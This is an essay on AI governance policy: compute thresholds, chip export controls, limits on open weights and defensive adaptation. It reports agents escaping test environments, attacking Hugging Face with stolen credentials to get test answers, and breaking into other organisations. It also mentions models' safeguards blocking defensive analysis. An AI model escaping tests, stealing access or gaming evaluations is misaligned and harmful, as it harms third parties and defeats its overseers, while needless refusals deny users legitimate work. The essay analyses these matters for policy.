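Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right. A company gives up little of its lead by hosting evaluators but could lose all of it by slowing down. Anthropic's choice therefore fits its new policy, since the other two steps depend on the developers close behind it. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied a few days later that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

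On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. They agreed to maintain internal controls, appoint an outside auditor and assign responsibility to a board committee. The accord is voluntary and not enforceable in court. The only newcomer among the signatories is xAI, which had received a failing grade from the Future of Life Institute in July. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral are not parties to the accord, and neither are American newcomers such as Reflection AI and Arcee. The accord could improve practice at the frontier without affecting the companies most likely to publish the next powerful open model.

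### The worst incidents happened at established laboratories

The best-documented cases of AI agents acting without permission in 2026 involved the companies with the highest safety grades. In July, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when they broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They used stolen credentials and further software flaws to enter part of its production systems, looking for the test answers, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). METR investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that looks for dangerous abilities in its models, told his staff to remember it as "the first true AI safety incident."

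Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that one of the models, Mythos 5, had made a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

The Future of Life Institute had stopped collecting evidence for its index on 3 June. It ranked OpenAI first of the nine companies for risk assessment, citing the company's wide range of tests and its work with outside testers. But the attack began in one of OpenAI's own tests. An index can show that a company tests its models for hacking skills without showing whether the test environment is secure.

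These incidents don't show that leaders are more careless than newcomers. Leaders have the most capable models and run far more agents, so they have more opportunities for this kind of failure. They are also more likely to notice an escape, and outside investigators have looked closely at what happened. A smaller company might never find out that its agents had broken into another firm, or might decide not to disclose it. A fair comparison would need the number of incidents per test or per agent, which nobody has counted.

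At least one newcomer's model has behaved similarly. The research firm Frontier Security said in DealStreetAsia's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment* that Kimi K3 escaped from a cybersecurity test environment that AISI developed. So agents from both new and established companies have broken out of tests, and inexperience can't be the only cause. It may be enough to put a capable model with a strong incentive to score highly in a badly sealed environment.

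The aftermath of the Hugging Face attack also suggests that refusing more requests doesn't always make a model safer. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with American frontier models, but their safeguards hindered the work, so it used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 instead.

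## What policies follow from low barriers

A policy that holds newcomers back has to rely on a barrier that still exists, such as their shortage of chips, and it stops working once they get past that barrier. Legislators who want to place duties on newcomers have to decide which developers matter enough to regulate, without burdening every student who rents computing power.

### Laws that start at a threshold

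Most legislators have used training compute to decide which models to regulate, because developers can estimate it before a model exists. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a *systemic risk* if it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The developer must test such a model for serious dangers, reduce them, report incidents and protect the weights from theft, even if the developer releases the model under an open licence. The dangers include chemical and biological weapons, hacking and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

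Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own tests, order changes and impose fines. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that some requests were about safety and went to developers of the most advanced models. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data or joined informal talks with the regulator. So the AI Office already deals with dozens of developers, though most are probably far from the frontier.

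California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting the compute used in later stages of training. These developers must publish basic information about new models and report critical safety incidents. Those that, together with their affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous year must also publish a safety framework and follow it.

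New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 covered developers that spent over $100 million on compute for frontier models. It also counted a distilled model as a frontier model if its compute cost more than $5 million. Amendments in 2026 replaced the spending test with a revenue test like California's. Illinois's SB 315 also applies only above a threshold, and a revenue test as high as California's would exempt the same small companies there.

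Public estimates of training compute give a rough idea of which newcomers these laws reach:

| Newcomer | Largest run with a public estimate | Above the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP? | Above California's 10²⁶ FLOP? |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | yes | yes |
| Mistral | over 10²⁵ FLOP | yes | not known |
| Moonshot | 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | no | no |
| DeepSeek | under 10²⁵ FLOP | no | no |
| Z.ai | under 10²⁵ FLOP | no | no |
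| Reflection AI | about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | no | no |
| Magic | 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | no | no |
| Arcee | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | no | no |

The newest models, such as Kimi K3, may have used more. Only xAI clearly meets every criterion, because its affiliates' income counts towards the $500 million.

The figure for Reflection AI includes a guess about the compute used for reinforcement learning. If Beam's 100 million attempts averaged 50,000 tokens each, generating them and training on them added only about 9 × 10²³ FLOP to the 3.3 × 10²⁴ used in pretraining. The attempts would have to average about 360,000 tokens for Beam to exceed the European threshold. Chips are idle much of the time during this kind of training, so a developer can spend a great deal on it without adding many FLOP.

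A more serious problem is that compute thresholds can separate equally capable models. Grok 4 is above both thresholds, while Kimi K2.5, which slightly outscored it with far less compute, is below both.

Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model that took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as Grok 4 did, and the compute needed for it then falls by a factor of r each year. Newcomers can build an equally capable model below a threshold of H after

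t = ln(5 × 10²⁶ / H) / ln r

years. California's threshold would cover such models for 18 months if r is 3, eight months if r is 10 and five months if r is 60. Europe's would last 43, 20 and 11 months. A lower threshold lasts longer, but it also covers more developers whose models are nowhere near dangerous.

In Europe, the pressure has been to raise the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that the Commission can change it without new legislation, and that France and Germany want it higher to ease the burden on local firms. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. In April the Commission still had not committed to a change, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold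 within months, Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. A higher threshold would keep the rules focused on the leaders as training runs grow, but would miss even more of the newcomers that reach old capabilities cheaply.

The AI Act partly addresses this problem by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold based on its abilities or number of users. That power suits cases like Kimi K2.5 much better than any compute threshold does. California regulators can't do this. The state's technology department will recommend new definitions each year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

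Neither threshold has much effect on companies that build on open-weight models. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, based its own model on Kimi K2.5 (Uren, 2026, *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*). Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a model provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Kimi K2.5, a third of the original compute is about 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than Arcee used to pretrain Trinity Large.

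A law could instead impose duties once a model reaches a set test score, as Magic's own 2024 policy did. That would treat Grok 4 and Kimi K2.5 alike, but regulators would need tests that developers can't easily fail on purpose, and they would have to replace those tests often.

The United States has no federal law of this kind. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act bill so it would override only weaker state laws and require audits when AI systems help build new models. According to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, the administration has its own framework for reviewing advanced models, but in October the framework was still unpublished and outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered.

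### Controls on chips

Chip controls rely on the most durable barrier so far. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, though it loosened the rules in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 to approved customers there. By 11 May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 75,000 for Alibaba, according to Lau and colleagues. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. If each chip ran at 400 trillion operations a second, Alibaba's 75,000 could do 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, about half of what xAI used to train Grok 4.

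The rough formula for the lag gives a sense of what such controls can achieve. If the leaders' compute and the newcomer's both grow by a factor of g a year, a policy that divides the newcomer's effective compute by f lengthens its lag by

ln f / (ln g + ln r)

years. With g at 4, halving a rival's compute adds 3.3 months if r is 3, 2.3 months if r is 10 and 1.5 months if r is 60. A single cut therefore buys a few months. Controls that hold a rival's compute flat while the leaders' quadruples every year are much stronger, because their effect keeps growing.

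Such controls only work if they cover rented chips too. Until 16 November 2026, Chinese developers could get around the American rules by renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. That day the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to close that gap. A week later it blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of helping to supply chips to China, along with six other companies in Southeast Asia. At the start of December, members of both parties in Congress were trying to add tighter chip rules to the annual defence bill. Under one proposal, Chinese companies could never again buy the most advanced chips or use them remotely.

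Kryś and colleagues describe another way around the rules, which they call *compute structuring*: a developer splits one training run among several cloud providers so that no provider sees a job large enough to report. Providers could look for clusters that regularly exchange large amounts of data, but they would have to share customer information to recognise the pattern. Kryś and colleagues still expect export controls to remain useful, because splitting a run doesn't reduce the total compute it needs. They suggest that governments also consider controlling networking equipment and fast memory.

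Export controls don't restrict newcomers in friendly countries. Reflection AI, an American newcomer, can buy as many chips as its investors will pay for, so a government that considered such companies a risk would need domestic rules.

### Limits on open weights

Restrictions on open-weight models rely on a barrier to access that disappears when the developer publishes the weights. People who have already downloaded a model can keep using it even if the law forbids it. Uko (2026) points out in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* that this could make an American ban on Chinese models nearly impossible to enforce.

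The Trump administration's Commerce Department drafted rules against Chinese open models in the summer of 2025, but officials who feared slowing American innovation had them dropped, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs blocking US access to Chinese AI models*. The administration considered restrictions again in July 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* relays a New York Times report that senior officials discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers. After technology companies protested, the administration turned to making American models more competitive.

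Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) report in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that by August the White House planned to exempt open models from its voluntary reviews of advanced AI. Mozilla, a browser developer that campaigns for open models, wrote in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it".

The argument continued in November, when two Republican committee chairs in the House urged the administration to bar federal agencies and their contractors from using Chinese open-weight models. Officials were separately considering whether to make companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, asked lawmakers to preserve access to open models (Dille,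 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

The committee chairs' own report gives weak support for a ban. Uren finds it vague about specific risks and prefers the report's proposal that the United States build up its own open models. To show how much a ban would disrupt, he notes that 60% of American requests on OpenRouter in August, measured in tokens, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token.

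Whether a restriction works depends on what it is meant to prevent. Keeping Chinese models out of government networks could reduce the risk of hidden flaws there. It would not stop a criminal from using a model against those networks, and The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* adds that such a restriction could deprive defenders of useful tools.

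To prevent misuse, a government has to act before a developer releases a model's weights. It could require the developer to test the model and withhold the weights while others fix the weaknesses it could exploit, a stricter version of GPT-2's staged release. But an American rule would bind American developers such as Reflection AI and Arcee, not China's Moonshot, so it would do little to delay misuse if Chinese developers had already released an equally capable model. The case for such a rule is strongest when an open model would be the first with a dangerous ability, and in that case the rule would probably need China's agreement.

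### Distillation and published methods

Leading developers can make distillation harder by closing suspicious accounts, limiting heavy use and hiding their models' reasoning. Governments can add sanctions, and the House report calls for a crackdown. If distillation cuts the compute a newcomer needs by a factor of three, stopping it completely would lengthen the newcomer's lag by about three and a half months, assuming g is 4 and r is 10.

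No measure will stop distillation completely. Leading companies can notice millions of exchanges with their models, but the s1 experiment needed only 1,000 examples to improve a good student model at competition maths, and no company can reliably spot so few among its ordinary customers' requests. A newcomer can also use an open-weight teacher without breaking anyone's terms. Blocking distillation is therefore most promising for new abilities, and only until an open model has them too. Hiding a model's reasoning to prevent distillation also makes it harder for customers and outside researchers to check how the model reached an answer.

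Restraint in publishing depends on know-how being a barrier to entry. Leading developers already keep most of their methods secret, so the main question is whether newcomers would do the same. DeepSeek and Moonshot have reasons to publish, because good methods attract staff and customers. Secrecy may not last long either, as DeepSeek showed by releasing R1 soon after OpenAI released o1.

Withholding only selected papers is more plausible. In 1940, American physicists withheld papers on fission but kept publishing other physics. AI researchers today might withhold methods for training over the internet, which would undermine controls on large clusters, and still publish safety research. Somebody would have to decide which papers to withhold. That decision would be hard because a method such as Muon looks harmless when it appears. Caps on compute are no substitute, since they would probably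 not slow the invention of new methods dramatically.

### The closing-window argument

The measures above gain months of time, so a government might prefer to wait and take stronger action if AI turns out to be very dangerous. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who also made the estimates of how much compute inventors use, argues in *The Closing Window* (2026) that this option may disappear.

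He starts with what a government would need to do to stop dangerous training runs. It would ban runs above a compute threshold, move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory and restrict research that makes the threshold useless. Rival countries would have to inspect each other. The plan targets training because the barrier is high there. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but a cluster of only a few can run it.

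Barnett identifies 15 ways to lose this option and judges how reversible each one is. Chips could spread too widely to find. Better methods could make it possible to train a dangerous model on a small, unmonitored cluster. A developer could train such a model, and nobody could then prove to a rival country that every copy had been deleted, because the weights of the largest open models fit into about one terabyte. The public could also become so dependent on AI that restraint becomes politically impossible.

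He points to four signs that the window is closing: the growing number of chips outside the main data centres, continued publication on training over the internet, developers' efforts to automate their own research, and increasingly capable models. He classes five of the 15 losses as almost impossible to reverse, and all five concern methods or models. A few loosely regulated newcomers could contribute to any of them.

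Barnett admits that nobody knows where the points of no return are. Researchers can't say how many untracked chips would be too many, or predict what a model will be able to do before they train it. He concludes that governments should act early by tracking chips, fitting new ones with devices that report their location, keeping chip manufacturing concentrated in a few places, developing ways to monitor what chips are doing, requiring developers to report dangerous capabilities, and opening talks with China.

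Catch-up rates give a rough idea of how long controls on training could last. A home graphics chip that sustains 100 trillion operations a second does about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP in a year. A dangerous model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today could be trained on one such chip within a year after 9.4 years if the compute required falls threefold annually, 4.5 years if it falls tenfold or 2.5 years if it falls sixtyfold. Nobody knows whether such rates can continue that long, and controls would weaken well before then because evaders could use hundreds of chips.

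The argument is convincing about the asymmetry between rules on chips, which a government can later relax, and published weights, which it can't recall. It is a weaker guide to timing, because without a measurable point of no return it would justify acting early in any year. Most of the recommended measures concern chips, but the losses that Barnett considers hardest to reverse come largely from better methods. His plan would need to restrict research to slow those losses, and he leaves the exact scope of the restrictions open. He suggests regularly interviewing researchers about their work, which could be effective while few people can advance the frontier, but would help much less once AI systems do the research.

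### Using the lag to prepare

If newcomers will get a capability anyway, governments can use the time before they do to prepare. Pilz and colleagues point out that the biggest spenders usually discover dangerous capabilities first and can then build defences with a better model than the attackers have. The biggest spenders also have more chips, so they can run more copies of a defensive system even after others match its quality. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach and colleagues similarly describe a "governance window" in which trusted organisations can work out safety procedures before powerful models are widespread.

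Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, calls this period an *adaptation buffer* in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She argues that once a leader reaches a dangerous capability, society has limited time before it spreads and should use that time to become more resilient. She considers this more realistic than trying to stop the spread, which would require increasingly intrusive surveillance as costs fall.

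In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Jamie Bernardi, Gabriel Mukobi and colleagues (2024) describe how society can respond at each stage of a harm. It can make harmful use of a model harder, stop that use from causing damage, or limit the damage afterwards. For example, a hospital could fix security flaws in its software to prevent hacking, and keep offline copies of its records so that it can keep working after an attack. Neither measure depends on who built the attacker's model, so both remain useful as the number of developers grows.

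A lag of four to ten months would give users time to fix many software flaws, but not all of them. Suppose defenders get a leading model on its release date and need two months to find flaws with it and write the fixes. Users then have two to eight months to install the fixes before an open model catches up. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of a set of critical flaws that attackers were known to exploit, and that about 8% were still open after a year. At that pace, nearly half of the flaws would still be open after two months, and somewhat more than 8% after eight months. The US government had publicly marked these flaws as urgent, so ordinary ones probably take longer to fix.

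A four-month lag is therefore long enough to write many fixes but not to get them installed. Roughly halving the time organisations take to install fixes would help about as much as halving rivals' compute. If organisations closed half of the flaws in 27 days instead of 55, about a fifth would remain open after two months. If their pace stayed the same, halving rivals' compute would add 2.3 months to the lag and leave almost the same share open. Faster patching also helps against every attacker, including those who use a leader's own model.

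This calculation is optimistic in some ways. Many older devices never receive fixes. Publishing a fix also reveals the flaw, and GLM-5.3 has already built attacks from fixes that Firefox's users had not yet received. Developers should therefore publish and distribute fixes at the same time. The calculation also assumes that leaders give defenders early access, which the lag doesn't guarantee.

Other defences take much longer than ten months. Building vaccine factories or replacing laboratory equipment, for example, takes years. Pilz and colleagues warn that some technologies favour the attacker, and that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model. For biological threats, governments would have to start preparing before any model has the capability, and measures that lengthen the lag are more valuable here than in software.

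### The case against raising barriers

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, thinks that attempts to keep powerful models in few hands could themselves cause the worst outcome. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) responds to proposals to license developers of frontier models. Howard argues that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as nobody can guarantee this of a computer or a pen. He concludes that a regulator that insists on safety must limit the public to a restricted service such as ChatGPT, while the company's insiders keep the full model.

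If AI becomes extremely powerful, those insiders gain enormous power over everyone else, including the governments that regulate them. Others will try to steal the model or train their own, so the restriction mainly excludes people who obey the law. Established companies would try to capture a licensing board. Howard thinks real enforcement would require surveillance of personal computers. He would rather regulate harmful uses, hold those responsible liable, require disclosure when AI controls sensitive infrastructure, and let many outside experts study the models and use them to build defences.

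Events since 2023 have supported parts of this. Outside evaluators could test GLM-5.2 thoroughly because they could run it themselves, and Hugging Face used it to analyse an attack when American models' safeguards got in the way. Commercial interests have also shaped the debate. The Decoder reports that OpenAI and Anthropic pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals, while Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta organised the opposition. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight" that was mostly about money and market power. Nvidia, for example, sells more chips when there are more developers. Financial motives are a reason to distrust both sides, but either could still be right.

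Other parts of Howard's argument have held up less well. He thought limits on training compute were already unenforceable because gamers could pool their graphics cards, but the largest models that start-ups had pretrained over the internet by mid-2025 were small and weak. He also argued that developing a model cannot be harmful, since a model does nothing until somebody uses it. But the attack on Hugging Face began in one of OpenAI's own tests. A test is a kind of use, so liability could still apply, but a law that applies only once a product reaches customers would come too late for such cases.

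His objection also applies to some policies far more than others. The state laws exempt small companies from their heaviest duties, so they burden leaders more than newcomers. Faster patching doesn't concentrate power. The objection applies much more to licences, chip tracking and research restrictions. Barnett would limit small buyers' direct purchases of chips and have them rent from large cloud companies instead. A newcomer could still train its own model, but a few companies would control who can do so. Barnett describes the costs of his measures today as relatively small, but he mostly doesn't count this concentration of control.

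Many researchers on both sides of the open-weights debate accept a test known as *marginal risk*. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2024) ask how much harm an open model adds beyond what people could already do with closed models, search engines and ordinary tools, after accounting for existing defences. They found that most earlier studies had not answered this question. Under this test, a model's ability to give a dangerous answer is not enough to justify a ban if the same answer is in a library book.

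The added risk of an open model can justify restrictions. Dario Amodei objected to Nvidia's defence of open models, arguing that a sufficiently capable one could help people turn public information into biological weapons. If so, the added risk would come from the model's skill in using information that was already public. For hacking, the added risk is roughly the attacks that a closed service would have refused or noticed, plus those that become worthwhile because the open model is cheaper.

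Judging models by their marginal risk has a weakness when there are many developers, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Ten models that each raise the danger by 5% could all pass, though together they raise it by 63%. A regulator can avoid this by keeping the baseline fixed for a year or two, or by comparing each model with the defences in place.

The concern about power also applies to the preparation that Toner and Pilz recommend. While only a leader has a capability, that leader decides which defenders may use it and may leave out hospitals or small countries. Wider early access would be fairer and would get more software repaired, but each additional user adds an opportunity for distillation or theft, which could shorten the lag.
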